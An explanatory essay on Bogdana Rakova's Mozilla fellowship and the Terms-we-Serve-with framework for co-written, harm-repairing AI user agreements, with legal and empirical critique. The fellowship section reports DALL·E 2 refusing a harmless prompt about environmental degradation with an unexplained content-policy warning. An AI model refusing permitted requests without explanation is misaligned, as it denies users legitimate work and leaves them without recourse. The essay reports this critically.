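# Bogdana Rakova's Mozilla Fellowship and the Terms-we-Serve-with Framework

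## What was the fellowship, and what problem did it address?

Bogdana Rakova, an engineer and researcher, was a Senior Fellow in Trustworthy AI at the Mozilla Foundation, the American nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, from 2022 to 2024. During the fellowship, she developed Terms-we-Serve-with (TwSw) with Megan Ma of Stanford Law School and Renee Shelby of Google. TwSw is a framework for user agreements, meaning the terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines that govern what a company and its users owe each other. Companies normally write these documents alone, and users must accept them in full or not use the product. Under TwSw, the communities that an AI system affects would help write the agreement, which would set out how the company must respond when the system harms them.

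### The fellowship

In March 2022, the Mozilla Foundation announced its first cohort of Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI, six people with fellowships of up to two years each. Besides Rakova, Mozilla chose Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who audits the datasets behind AI models; Amber Sinha, then director of India's Centre for Internet and Society; Apryl Williams, who studies race and dating platforms at the University of Michigan; Lori Regattieri, a Brazilian climate-justice strategist; and Neema Iyer, founder of the Ugandan civic-technology collective Pollicy. The announcement also included Brandi Geurkink, who held a separate policy fellowship.

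The Mozilla Foundation lists Rakova's term as 2022–2024 on her profile page. The cohort started in March 2022 (Mozilla Foundation, 2022). Mozilla was still recruiting in 2021, although the dates 2021–2023 also circulate.

Mozilla's public material on the fellowship does not include Rakova's pay. Neither Mozilla Foundation's *Call for Senior Fellows*, which opened recruitment for the 2022 cohort, nor the announcement of the winners gives a figure. The nearest figure is from the 2024 round, when Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellows* page listed $100,000 a year for full-time work, plus money for wellbeing, travel and project costs, but nothing ties that rate to Rakova's contract. The Ford Foundation also funded the programme, approving $1.75 million over three years in August 2022 as core support for Mozilla's fellowships as a whole.

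Rakova came from industry. She had been a research manager on the Responsible AI team at the consulting firm Accenture, built AI models at Samsung Research America, and co-founded a company that applied AI to manufacturing. She had also held a fellowship at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together on AI policy. The Mozilla Foundation announced a technical project for her, with no mention of communities drafting anything. She was to explore computable contracts, whose terms are written so that software can check whether a company meets them, as building blocks for transparency between people and consumer technology companies. In a later update, the foundation described an open-source tool, Computational Terms of Service (COTOS), that would give users a new way to settle disputes with companies. The test case was recommender systems, the models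 that select what a person sees on a large platform.

Rakova's essay *Computer Says No*, written in April 2022, the second month of the fellowship, helps explain why the project expanded beyond the tool. She described sending a prompt to DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, through a friend who had early access. The prompt asked for the model's "feelings for environmental degradation", and she received a reply that the request might not follow the content policy. Rakova read the policy's list of forbidden categories, which included violence, deception and political content, but could not tell which one her prompt fell under. Her only recourse was a support email address, which she compared to a black hole. She conceded that no harm came of the incident, but pointed out that AI systems also make opaque decisions about parole and health insurance.

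Software that checks terms would not have helped much here, because the company had promised her no explanation that software could check. Rakova wrote that she and Ma were looking for agreements with a real "meeting of the minds" between company and user. Two months later, Rakova, Ma and Shelby published *Terms-we-Serve-with* (2022), a short manifesto with five elements, one of which was computable contracts.

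### Consent without agreement

In contract law, a contract requires a "meeting of the minds", or mutual assent, which means that both parties must agree to its terms. Each must also give something in return for what it gets, which lawyers call consideration. When one person sells another a bicycle, the seller gives up the bicycle and the buyer gives up the money. Both can see what they are giving up, and they can haggle.

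Terms of service are contracts of adhesion, in which one far stronger party sets the terms and the other can only accept or reject them. In *Terms-we-Serve-with*, a longer 2023 article that shares the manifesto's title, Rakova, Shelby and Ma add that users know they get access to the product, but what they give up in return is much harder to see. Companies describe it across several documents in legal language and can change it later without clearly telling anyone. Rakova and her coauthors conclude that users cannot give reliable consideration at all, since nobody has defined what they are giving up.

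This is better read as a complaint about the law than as an account of it, because courts do enforce these agreements. The history behind the complaint comes largely from Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School. Packaged software came with a "shrinkwrap" licence, which the buyer supposedly accepted by tearing open the plastic or using the program. According to Lemley's *Terms of Use* (2006), no court had enforced one by the mid-1990s, but ten years later most courts that faced the question had done so, on the theory that people agree by using what they have already bought. By then, every court to consider the later "clickwrap" licence, where the user clicks "I agree", had found it enforceable. A growing number had also accepted "browserwrap" (Lemley writes "browsewrap"), where terms posted somewhere on a website treat use of the site as agreement, whether the visitor knows it or not.

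Clicking a button is, if anything, a clearer sign of agreement than tearing plastic, but browserwrap requires no separate act of agreement. Even legal training does not seem to make people read the terms. Chief Justice John Roberts has admitted that he does not read them, according to the textbook chapter *Consumer and Online Licensing*.

Lemley's survey also found that courts enforcing browserwrap licences almost always did so against businesses, and that nearly all the decisions refusing enforcement were made to protect consumers. Rakova and colleagues omit this when they retell the history. In 2006, ordinary users therefore had more protection from the most extreme kind of agreement than the three-step story suggests.

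By 2022 Lemley was more pessimistic. In the abstract of his paper *The Benefit of the Bargain*, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Mark Lemley paper proposes presumption*, he writes that an average person might enter a dozen or more contracts in a day, often without knowing it. Continuing to use a product bought years ago can be enough. He adds that courts defer to the wording of these documents more than ever, even as the documents reflect less and less agreement.

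Lemley proposes a legal presumption that standard forms do not override contract law's default rules, which apply where the parties have not agreed on anything else, unless the customer makes an informed choice. Except in negotiated deals between sophisticated parties, a company that wanted different terms would have to let customers choose between those terms and the default rules. This would weaken the standard form, whereas Rakova, Shelby and Ma would keep it and change who writes it. Their approach needs only a willing company, though finding one may be harder than getting courts or legislators to act, as Lemley's proposal requires.

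Fairer defaults and clearer buttons do little for people who had no part in the agreement. Rakova and colleagues give the example of exam-proctoring software, which monitors students while they sit an exam remotely. The university is the vendor's customer, and it chooses the product and imposes it on students. A student may understand the risks but has no direct exchange with the vendor and no practical way to refuse, so more disclosure would change nothing.

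Suppose the software flags a student for cheating because its face detection works badly on dark skin. The university can choose whether to raise the problem with its supplier. The student had no part in negotiating the contract, and clicking through a page of terms before the exam, if there was one, would have recorded their consent without giving them any bargaining power. Lemley's default rules might well improve the contract, but it would still be between the university and the supplier. This seems the strongest case for something like TwSw, because the student lacks standing to object, and better information would not provide it.

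### Algorithmic harm and algorithmic reparation

The student has experienced an algorithmic harm. In the 2022 manifesto, Rakova and colleagues used the term for incidents that result from algorithmic systems, or from people's interactions with them, and lead to social, material or ecological harm. In 2023 they switched to a definition from Shelby's other research, which describes algorithmic harms as the adverse experiences people have because of how a system operates in the world. Under both definitions, the harm arises when the system is used, so nobody can find all of it by inspecting a model before release.

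The later definition comes from a review of the computing literature. In it Shelby, Rismani, Henne and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, sorted harms into five kinds:

- representational harms, such as demeaning stereotypes
- allocative harms, where a system distributes money or opportunities unfairly
- quality-of-service harms, where it works worse for some groups than for others
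- interpersonal harms, such as abuse that technology makes easier
- social system harms, which fall on society at large

They also found that machine-learning papers often cite harm as a reason for technical work but less often study it. User agreements have a similar gap. Rakova and colleagues observe that they mostly deal with privacy, because the laws that shape them are about data, and often omit representational and allocative harms altogether. The proctored student might find several paragraphs on how long the vendor keeps the video but nothing about false accusations.

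TwSw applies to this gap the idea of algorithmic reparation, which Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang proposed in 2021. They argued that those who build algorithmic systems should name, unmask and undo structural harms. Williams was in Rakova's Mozilla cohort, and the Mozilla Foundation's summary of the idea includes the option of getting rid of a system entirely. That goes beyond the usual aim of making a model equally accurate for everyone, since such a model can still serve an unjust purpose.

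Rakova and colleagues extend the idea from algorithms to contracts. They call a user agreement reparative if it has mechanisms that allow and encourage the repair of algorithmic harm. For the student, that might mean a named place to complain, a person with the authority to overturn the flag, and a requirement that the vendor admit the error.

### The 2019 forerunner

Rakova had been working on terms of service well before her Mozilla fellowship. In *Dynamic Algorithmic Service Agreements Perspective*, Rakova and Kahn (2019), then both at Accenture, set out five concerns about terms of service for AI systems and proposed a software remedy, the Dynamic Algorithmic Service Agreement (DASA). A DASA is a set of scripts on an open-source platform. The user chooses which scripts to run and adjusts their settings. Whenever the AI system produces a result, the scripts check it for certain properties,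 on the user's own device if necessary. Both the company and outsiders can write scripts, and Rakova and Kahn hoped that writing them would become as routine as software testing.

Rakova and Kahn's worked example is a recommender system. One script would track its "barrier to exit", a measure of how much effort a user must make before the system registers a change in taste. If the score rose above a threshold, the script would warn the user that a filter bubble might be forming. The table lists the five concerns, the check that Rakova and Kahn sketched for each, and what became of each in TwSw.

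| Concern in 2019 | What terms of service lack | Possible check on a recommender | In the 2023 version of TwSw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating and enabling change | Room for people's preferences and identities to shift | Warn when the barrier to exit is too high | No heading of its own; echoed in the demand for ongoing consent |
| Co-constitution | A channel for user feedback | Combine scripts from civil rights groups, journalists and social scientists | Kept |
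| Reflexive directionality | An account of how data lead to outcomes | Try to re-identify the user from the recommendations, to test whether the company anonymised the data | Absent |
| Friction | A way to object to one change without leaving the platform | Explain a recommendation and let the user correct the system | Kept |
| Generativity | Terms that suit a particular city or community | Let a school board add a check for age-appropriate content | No heading of its own; close to the new sense of co-constitution |

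Two of the five names remain, but both have changed meaning. In 2019, co-constitution referred to a problem of timing. People may not know that a system discriminates against them until it has done so, which makes it hard to write adequate terms in advance. Rakova and Kahn proposed letting many organisations contribute code. In TwSw, the word means that affected communities are paid to help draft the agreement itself. Friction used to mean a user's objections to new terms, and now also covers conflicts among everyone with a stake in the system and the system's own failures. The scripts, which were the whole agreement in 2019, became a single element called "verification" in the 2022 manifesto. By 2023 that heading had also been dropped, and open-source tools appeared mainly as a way to report harm.

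Rakova and Kahn called their proposal work in progress and left prototypes to later research. Some of the checks are easy to imagine as code, but others are not. For example, they suggest that social scientists could write scripts for "satisfaction with life", but they don't explain how to compute that from a list of recommended films. Rakova and Kahn also leave the legal status of a DASA unsettled. They present it as a form of self-regulation and say they do not mean to replace terms of service, yet they also write of "legally binding" agreements.

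That ambiguity matters most when a check fails. The user sees a warning, but the company's own terms still apply, and the script's finding doesn't create any obligation to the user. Most of what TwSw adds, such as rights to refuse, complain and go to mediation, concerns what happens after the warning.

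## What does the Terms-we-Serve-with framework ask for?

In the 2023 article, Rakova and colleagues set out five dimensions of a user agreement that would help repair algorithmic harm: co-constitution, addressing friction, refusal, complaint, and disclosure-centered mediation. They wrote mainly for startups and policymakers and left room for others to add dimensions. The list works as an agenda for discussion and, unlike a technical standard, has no thresholds for a company to pass or fail. In a series of blog posts for the Mozilla Foundation, Rakova and her coauthors turned the dimensions into questions for a team to answer before it builds, deploys or buys an AI system.

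### Co-constitution

A company that adopted TwSw would start by finding out whom its system affects. Rakova and colleagues decline to define "community" in advance. Its members might share a neighbourhood, an interest or an experience of discrimination, and a lending system will affect different groups from a health app. The company would therefore need advice from people who understand the field and its power relations. It would put groups that already face systemic inequality first, pay them, and write the agreement with them. Together they would decide what the system is for and what the company must do when the system causes harm or doesn't work.

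The idea comes from participatory design, which *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) traces to Scandinavian workers who helped design their own workplace technology in the 1970s. Rakova and colleagues combine it with contract theory. They cite experiments by the legal scholar Zev Eigen, in which people who knew the relevant conditions and could change even one term negotiated over it before they consented. This encouraging result comes from individuals bargaining over a single term, whereas a group that drafts a whole agreement has to settle its own disagreements first.

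The Mozilla Foundation posts include questions for builders about how they reward the people who contribute and whether the system affects anyone who has no representative in the discussion. For the exam-proctoring vendor, those unrepresented people obviously include the students and, less obviously, a flatmate who walks past the camera.

In the 2022 manifesto, Rakova and colleagues imagined TwSw being adopted by MetaForest, an invented company that restores ecosystems with drones and machine learning. MetaForest could no longer rewrite its terms alone, because any later change to its agreement would need approval in workshops with local communities, policymakers and others. The 2023 article has no such rule, only a general demand for ongoing consent.

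### Addressing friction

"Friction" in the Terms-we-Serve-with framework covers disputes among the drafters as well as the system's failures. Rakova and colleagues want companies to bring both into the open before launch and to keep looking for them afterwards.

This dimension draws on design justice, a movement that centres the people design usually marginalises, and on critical design, which uses imagined products to question norms rather than to solve a set problem. Rakova and colleagues also borrow from Aimi Hamraie and Kelly Fritsch, who describe disabled people as experts in redesigning everyday life and treat their refusal to comply with inaccessible systems as protest. A proctoring vendor that took this seriously would treat a disabled student's workaround as information about the product, rather than flagging it as cheating, as it might well do at present.

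Ordinary terms of service often leave users with little recourse when a system fails, because they include a promise not to hold the company liable. Rakova and colleagues compare the fictional consent behind such clauses to a dark pattern, an interface design that misleads people. One of the Mozilla Foundation questions is what builders understand about how their system fails, and another is how different people experience those failures. A vendor that knew its face detection worked badly on dark skin would have to tell the drafters, which would make the usual waiver of liability hard to write.

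Rakova also uses "friction" to mean deliberate slowness in a design. In the second of the Mozilla Foundation posts, she draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, effortful thinking to suggest that AI products could prompt more of the slow kind. Her examples include Twitter's prompt to read an article before sharing it and Apple's weekly screen time report. She admits that consent pop-ups also slow people down, yet ask them to agree to things they have no time to understand. So a pause helps only if the user learns something from it and can act on it.

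Addressing friction is the most loosely defined of the five dimensions. It covers disputes among drafters, which call for a meeting, product failures, which need fixing, and prompts, which are changes to the interface. A company could cheaply add a prompt and report that it had addressed friction.

### Refusal

Hospitals and researchers use informed consent as a procedure for getting permission. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin argued in 2016 that institutions should also expect people to decline, an idea she called informed refusal. Rakova and colleagues apply this idea to user agreements. The company would have to state in the agreement how people can refuse, let them refuse even after they first accept, and look for a fair alternative for those who do. In *Engaging on Responsible AI terms*, Rakova (2023) drafted a sample clause that would let a user refuse a single term.

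A fair alternative for the student would be another way to sit the exam. Only the university can offer that, so the vendor would have to make it a condition of sale. Rakova and colleagues don't discuss this step.

The framework also calls for groups to be able to refuse. Its examples of collective refusal are bug bounties, which reward people for finding faults, and community-led audits. The proposal is weaker than it sounds, because these can show a company what is wrong with its system but don't let anyone stop it.

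The 2022 manifesto had a stronger form of refusal, called "veto power". MetaForest's agreement specified when the company must take a machine-learning model out of service, for instance when changes in the ecosystem had made it biased. Such a veto protects everyone the system affects, not only the person who refuses to use it. Even then, there was little practical guidance. The Mozilla Foundation questions under "veto power" cover what feedback would help people oversee the AI, who needs to see that feedback and who should not, but they don't cover who can switch the system off.

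### Complaint

Rakova and colleagues cite research on online shopping showing that people who complain mostly want the problem fixed. They also draw on the feminist scholar Sara Ahmed, whose book *Complaint!* (2021) treats complaints as evidence about institutions. Ahmed argues that the trouble begins well before anyone files a complaint, and that an organisation's response shows whether it is willing to look for the cause.

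A company would have to agree with communities in advance how it will respond to failures, though Rakova and colleagues accept that nobody can predict them all. People should also be able to use open-source tools to report harm to archives run by trusted third parties, so that the company could not quietly delete the reports. A single student cannot tell whether a false flag was bad luck, but an archive of reports from many universities might show that the software flags dark-skinned students more often.

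However, the archive would not clear the student's name. Rakova and colleagues set no deadline for answering a complaint and do not say who must have the authority to reverse a decision, so a company could support an excellent archive and still leave each complainant waiting.

In Mozilla Foundation's *designing critical feminist interventions*, the last post in the series, Rakova writes about training a "feminist ear" to hear complaints and act on them. The first post contains more practical questions about what in the organisation keeps builders from hearing complaints, and whether the builders have ever sent feedback to an app themselves or, if not, what stopped them.

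### Disclosure-centered mediation

If the vendor found that its software was wrong about the student, under the fifth dimension it would disclose the error and apologise, and the two sides would try to settle the dispute through a neutral mediator they had both chosen. The vendor would also have to tell people beforehand that it uses AI and how the system might affect them. The Mozilla Foundation questions cover what a company needs to disclose, to whom, and what action could follow.

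Rakova and colleagues take medical error as their model. They cite research by the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt, and report that patients and physicians both want an explanation and an apology after a mistake. They argue that disclosure alone is too weak, because the organisation largely decides what to reveal and a layperson has to take it on trust. Mediation gives the injured person a chance to respond. They suggest rethinking the clauses that limit a company's liability along these lines.

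In 2022 they imagined a "Forgiveness Forum" for this purpose, and the Mozilla series still listed forgiveness alongside reparation and apology. The 2023 article omits forgiveness but keeps the other two. This is an improvement, because forgiveness is the injured person's to give, and an agreement that a company signs should not presume it.

### How the list changed

The table matches the dimensions across the three versions by what each was meant to do.

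| Purpose | June 2022 manifesto | Mozilla blog series | 2023 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting with communities | Co-constitution | Co-constitution | Co-constitution |
| Dealing with conflict and failure | Productive friction | Speculative friction | Addressing friction |
| Saying no | Veto power | Veto power | Refusal |
| Detecting and reporting harm | Verification | Complaint | Complaint |
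| Responding to harm | Accountability | Disclosure-centered mediation | Disclosure-centered mediation |

"Veto power" was the last of the old names to change. Rakova had already replaced it with "informed refusal" in a workshop abstract she wrote while the article was in peer review.

The change from verification to complaint matters more, because it removed computable contracts, the fellowship's original subject, from the list. MetaForest's software estimated how many carbon credits landowners could sell, and Rakova and colleagues worried that it might shortchange farmers in the Global South. In 2022, verification therefore meant that a computable contract would check every estimate automatically and that farmers could separately report estimates they thought unfair. Only the reporting stayed on the list, as the complaint dimension. In the blog series, Rakova and her coauthors were only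 "evaluating" computable contracts as a way to carry out parts of the framework.

People can complain about harms that no script would catch, such as feeling humiliated by a chatbot's replies. But they have to notice the harm first. A farmer whose estimate is ten per cent too low may never know, though software easily finds this kind of error.

### Participation-washing

Sloane and colleagues warned in 2020 that machine learning was heading for "participation-washing", in which organisations involve people in ways that exploit them or lend approval to decisions already made. They distinguish three kinds of participation:

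- participation as work, such as labelling images or correcting a system's errors, often without pay or even consent
- participation as consultation, where designers hold a few workshops and may then ignore what they hear
- participation as justice, a long-term partnership that benefits both sides

Co-constitution is meant to be the third kind. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can do it well, because companies want products they can bring to new markets at little extra cost, while partnerships have to be maintained in each new place.

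Rakova and colleagues cite this paper and concede the danger. They add that some people cannot easily get to the places where participation happens, and that taking part is risky for others, such as undocumented migrants. In response, they propose paying drafters and giving priority to marginalized groups.

Paying participants answers the charge of unpaid labour, at least if the payments continue. A fee for one afternoon's workshop would not be enough. *The urban right to AI* (2026) notes that many participatory projects depend on sustained compensation, training and translation, and that without institutional support only people with time and expertise can take part.

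Giving priority to marginalized groups also addresses a real failure. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, studied 22 documents on three American public-sector technologies. One was a tool that scores families in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for the risk of child maltreatment. The county described community engagement as a priority and counted six meetings about the project. The outside stakeholders in its records were caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The families the tool scores do not appear as participants in any of the documents. A rule that put those families first would have made their absence hard to miss.

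But neither measure gives the drafters power over the result. Large American companies took up participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Power to the People?* that it improved some products but was very unlikely to empower the people involved. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten, and found that commercial priorities are still the main reason companies involve stakeholders.

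Pandey and Saxena's other two cases suggest what is missing. In Detroit, residents spent years opposing police facial recognition, and the city council heard their testimony and extended the contract anyway. Oakland's residents had more success, which Pandey and Saxena attribute to four conditions. TwSw meets these only in part:

| Condition in Oakland | Nearest thing in TwSw |
|---|---|
| A binding power to say no, fixed in law before any consultation | Refusal by individuals; the 2022 veto was closer |
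| An oversight body independent of the institution | Outside archives and a neutral mediator, neither with power over the company |
| The burden of proof on the institution | None; people must report the harm themselves |
| A review every year | Ongoing consent and engagement, with no fixed review |

Even Oakland's privacy commission struggled. It had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had withheld documents the commission had requested. The comparison with TwSw is also imperfect, because Pandey and Saxena looked at three public bodies, chosen for contrast. A city council can pass a law to restrain its police, but a company's users have no equivalent power, which if anything makes the problem worse for TwSw. Rakova and colleagues have a good answer to the charge that participation exploits people, but they offer much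 less to paid drafters whose advice the company ignores.

### Apology in place of accountability

An apology is easy for a company to make, and mediation can keep a dispute out of court, so a company could use either to avoid accountability. Rakova writes in the Mozilla series that disclosure is not meant for that purpose. In the article, she and her coauthors acknowledge that justice needs more than an apology, including material resources, legal frameworks and institutions that can guarantee the harm will not happen again.

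*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what companies do after harm. The researchers used a language model to classify the responses to 1,060 AI incidents in a public database, and checked a sample against human judgements. The table shows the share of incidents that drew each response.

| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51% |
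| Change to the AI system's design | 11% |
| Compensation to those harmed | 6% |
| Withdrawal of the product or feature | 4% |

The first figure includes denials and attempts to justify the product as well as apologies. After one crash, for instance, Tesla released vehicle logs that suggested the driver was at fault. The database also relies on public sources such as news reports, so it will miss private settlements. Still, the gap between statements and compensation is large, and Xiao and colleagues found that the apologies were often vague and led to nothing further.

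An apology under TwSw would be more specific than the usual statement, which is a real advantage, because the company would have to disclose the error first. But the fifth dimension does not require the company to provide the resources and guarantees that Rakova and colleagues mention. It sets no compensation and does not oblige the company to fix the system before using it again. A mediator can help two sides agree but normally cannot impose a result, so a company can choose to apologise and do nothing more.

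The medical comparison makes this look safer than it is, because a patient who receives an apology can often still sue, which gives the hospital a reason to offer something more. In 2022, Rakova and colleagues recommended mediation partly because going to court is so arduous, and they do not specify in the later article that users would keep the right to sue. The reply therefore correctly describes what justice needs, but it does not answer the objection to the dimension as written. To answer it, an agreement would have to preserve the right to sue, provide for compensation, and bar the company from using the faulty feature until it had fixed the error.

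## What would such an agreement say, and would it bind a company?

Terms-we-Serve-with clauses would bind a company that put them in its user agreement, as other contract terms do, but no law makes a company adopt them. How much the company would have to do depends on the wording. In October 2023, Rakova published sample clauses through CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, and several of them would commit a company to less than they first appear to.

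### The sample clauses

Rakova wrote text that a company could paste into its terms of service. In plain words, it provides that:

- users should report any harm they think the service has caused them, and an "independent external accountability forum" will verify and review the reports
- the company and the user will settle any dispute through arbitration, where a private decision-maker imposes a result, or through mediation
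- the company will not pay for indirect and similar losses where nobody has shown "demonstrable harm"
- users may negotiate their terms through a third party's tool, including the terms on liability and disputes, and may reopen them later
- users who would rather not negotiate, or who reject a particular term, can explain why

She also wants companies to explain, at the point where people use a product, how it relies on AI and how it might fail.

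Rakova's template leaves a blank where the name of the outside forum should go. The clause leaves most of the difficult decisions open, including who appoints the forum, who pays for it, and whether the company must act on what it finds. A company could fill the blank with an advisory panel of its own choosing.

Under the refusal clause, the company promises to listen to a user's reasons for rejecting a term and to learn from them, but it does not promise that the term will stop applying.

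The liability clause, by contrast, may be more generous to users than Rakova intended. Damages mostly compensate people for harm, so someone who can show no harm would usually recover nothing even without the clause. The company's lawyers would probably notice that an exclusion limited to such people gives it almost no protection.

### One user under two agreements

Suppose a tenant moves out and her landlord keeps her $1,800 deposit. She asks a chatbot how long she has to challenge this, and it tells her 90 days. The legal limit is 30. She files on day 60, and the court rejects her claim as too late.

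Under standard terms, she would probably face the waiver of liability that Rakova and colleagues criticise. A court might refuse to enforce it, but she would have to defeat it before anyone considered the chatbot's mistake. The table compares her position under such terms and under Rakova's clauses.

| Stage | Typical standard terms | Rakova's clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Before she asks | Perhaps a general warning in the terms | An explanation in the product of how it might fail |
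| Reporting the error | A support address, with no promised outcome | A feedback channel, with review by the unnamed forum |
| Claiming the $1,800 | The liability clause stands in her way | The clause does not block her if she shows harm |
| Proving the harm | Her job | Still her job, in practice |
| Deciding the dispute | A court, or an arbitrator if the terms require one | An arbitrator, or a mediator who cannot impose a result |

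Rakova's clauses would improve the tenant's chances but would not guarantee her the money. Removing an exclusion of liability does not itself make the company liable, so she would still need a legal ground for her claim, such as negligence or a broken promise about the service. The clearer warning might even help the company, which could argue that she knew not to rely on the answer.

The clause also doesn't specify who must prove the harm, so in an ordinary dispute the person making the claim would have to. The tenant can save the conversation and look up the correct deadline, but proving that she would have filed on time and won is harder. An arbitrator who thought she had an even chance against the landlord might value her loss at $900.

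Her case is easy because she lost a definite sum. Someone whom a chatbot demeans with a stereotype has no comparable loss to document, and such representational harms are among those that Rakova and her coauthors most want user agreements to cover. A stricter agreement could require the company to hand over its logs and explain the error once a user makes a plausible complaint.

The arbitration clause is the oddest choice. Companies already put mandatory arbitration into many consumer and employment contracts, and critics complain that it makes people give up the right to sue before any dispute arises. In *The Behavioral Theory of Contract*, Eigen (2009) compared employees of a national electronics retailer, who had signed an arbitration agreement to get their jobs, with MBA students who considered a similar clause. The students, who had more education and better job prospects, were significantly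 more likely to believe they could get out of the clause. If users are similar, those with the fewest alternatives will be the most likely to assume they cannot go to court.

Under Rakova's wording, the tenant could try to negotiate the clause away when she signed up, though hardly anyone thinks about litigation at that point. It would be simpler to let her choose between mediation, arbitration and court after the dispute arises.

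### What software could check

Part of the original plan was for software, rather than users, to detect when a company broke its terms. In the 2022 manifesto, Rakova and colleagues proposed doing this with a computable contract that would check MetaForest's carbon-credit estimates. MetaForest's model produces these estimates from satellite and drone images, and a regulatory process has to validate the credits before landowners can sell them. Carbon markets already use smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions, but the MetaForest contract would check compliance rather than move money.

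The manifesto contains no rule for the software to apply, but suppose the agreement requires every estimate to be within 5 per cent of a ground survey. If the survey supports credits for 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the model estimates 900, the software can flag the 10 per cent shortfall without waiting for the farmer to complain. This check requires a survey, and surveying every farm would defeat much of the purpose of using satellites. In practice, MetaForest might survey a sample of farms and check the rest for warning signs, such as old images or very different estimates for neighbouring plots.

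Fairness is harder to put into code. The software could compare the average error for smallholders with the error for large estates, but only after people had chosen which groups to compare and how large a gap to tolerate. It could not determine whether the survey method undervalues smallholders' mixed plots, or what share of the sale price a farmer deserves. Rakova and her coauthors seem to have recognised this, since they gave farmers a separate way to raise "equity and justice concerns".

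The same division applies to the tenant's chatbot. Software can easily confirm that a warning appeared on her screen, or that the company sent her report to the outside forum. The parties could ask another AI model whether the legal answer was correct, and it might judge this well. But either side could dispute its judgement, and they would still need someone to resolve that dispute.

COTOS, the open-source tool planned for the fellowship, could have tested the idea, but there is no clear evidence that Rakova released it. Computable contracts of this kind therefore still seem to lack a public demonstration on a real user agreement.

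### Reading and bargaining

People tend not to read agreements, even well-drafted ones. Rakova cites research by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimating that reading a year's worth of privacy policies would take nearly 76 working days. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) tracked the browsing of 45,091 households across 66 online software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence.

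The study tested the common argument that standard terms don't need regulating because a few careful readers will take their business elsewhere and so force sellers to treat everyone decently. One or two readers per thousand shoppers are probably too few to do that. This is a problem for TwSw too, because a company that adopted fairer terms could expect very few new customers to notice.

Rakova suggests replacing some of the reading with a game or quiz. Frischmann and Rajtmajer go further in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law* (2026), arguing that the law should require evidence that people have understood what they agree to. They point out that companies already test comprehension in online ethics training, so the cost need not be prohibitive. A quiz might have taught the tenant that chatbots get deadlines wrong, but it would not have given her a better contract, and a high score could make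 it harder for her to complain later.

Bargaining has a similar drawback. *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets* argues that consent moves work from companies to individuals, who must gather the information, make the decision and live with the result. An offer to negotiate adds to that work. A user who negotiated over her data but not the liability clause would also seem to have accepted that clause knowingly.

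Cost is a fairly weak objection to offering negotiation, at least if people ignore the offer as reliably as they ignore licences. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users and one in a thousand asks to change a term. At half an hour each, the 10,000 requests would take 5,000 hours, or roughly three people's working year. Keeping track of thousands of different contracts would cost more, although a short menu of alternative terms would limit that. But the cost is manageable mainly because so few people negotiate, which also means the clause does little for the other 9,990,000 users.

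### Eigen's experiment

The best evidence for giving people a choice is an experiment by Eigen, which Rakova and her coauthors cite. Eigen offered people a free DVD for completing an online survey and randomly assigned 1,860 of them to four groups. Three groups agreed to a contract that included a promise to finish the survey. He did not tell them that it had 480 questions, each on its own page with a four-second wait before the next. He counted how many questions people answered before they first tried to quit.

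| Group | How people encountered the promise | Average questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | In the fine print | 82.4 |
| Minor choice | In the fine print, after choosing how researchers could contact them | 91.9 |
| Real choice | They chose it over giving up their pick of DVD | 106.8 |
| No contract | They made no promise | 78.1 |

People who had chosen the promise answered about 30 per cent more questions than people who found it in boilerplate, and the difference was statistically significant. There was no detectable difference between the boilerplate contract and no contract, or between the minor choice and boilerplate. When people tried to leave, Eigen's program showed them one of several messages asking them to continue. An appeal to keep their word worked best, while a reminder that they were in breach of contract worked no better than a plain request. *When and Why Individuals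 Obey Contracts* (Eigen, 2012), a journal article on the same experiment, reached the same broad conclusions.

Some of the gap may come from who remained in the real-choice group. Eigen dropped the 26 people who gave up their pick of DVD rather than promise to finish, and they may well have been the most likely to quit. The averages also cover 266 of the 454 people assigned to that group, compared with 381 of the 484 in the boilerplate group.

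A bigger problem for TwSw is that Eigen's experiment shows only that choice can make people keep a promise to the drafter. Choosing between two options he had written made his participants work longer on a tedious survey for him. The experiment provides no evidence that they got better terms, or that the drafter would keep its own promises to them.

It does give companies a reason to offer some choice, if they want users to respect rules on, say, abuse or copying. Rakova and her coauthors have a different reason in mind, and this one would lead a company to let users choose among terms that make little difference to its business.

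Bad publicity can also push a company to change its terms. Eigen describes how, in early 2009, a consumer blog drew attention to new Facebook terms that gave the company broad rights over people's uploads. Facebook invited comments on a replacement, revised its draft, and gave users a week to vote between the old document and the revised draft. Facebook wrote both versions, but users still had more say than those of a large platform normally get. Eigen suggests that Facebook had more reason to give way than an employer would, because its users could leave more easily than workers can quit a job.

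### Consent as an obstacle, and consent by panel

If companies have little reason to agree, one alternative is to make the existing bargain too expensive for them, as Guggenberger proposes in *Consent as Friction* (2025). He starts from a July 2023 ruling in which the European Court of Justice held that Meta needed real consent to collect personal data for targeted advertising and could not rely on its boilerplate terms. On his reading, that means offering an equivalent service without the tracking for at most a small fee, letting people withdraw consent at any time, and asking again before using the data for something new. He expects these requirements to make personalised advertising commercially unattractive, and he welcomes that.

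Guggenberger's American evidence comes from Illinois and Texas, where laws require companies to get consent before collecting biometric data such as face scans. He credits those laws with leading several major technology companies not to launch facial recognition products. This is a much larger change in corporate behaviour than any sample clause has produced. But the laws work by discouraging a practice altogether, so they offer little to someone harmed by a lawful product. The tenant, for example, received a wrong answer, which stricter consent rules for her data would not have corrected.

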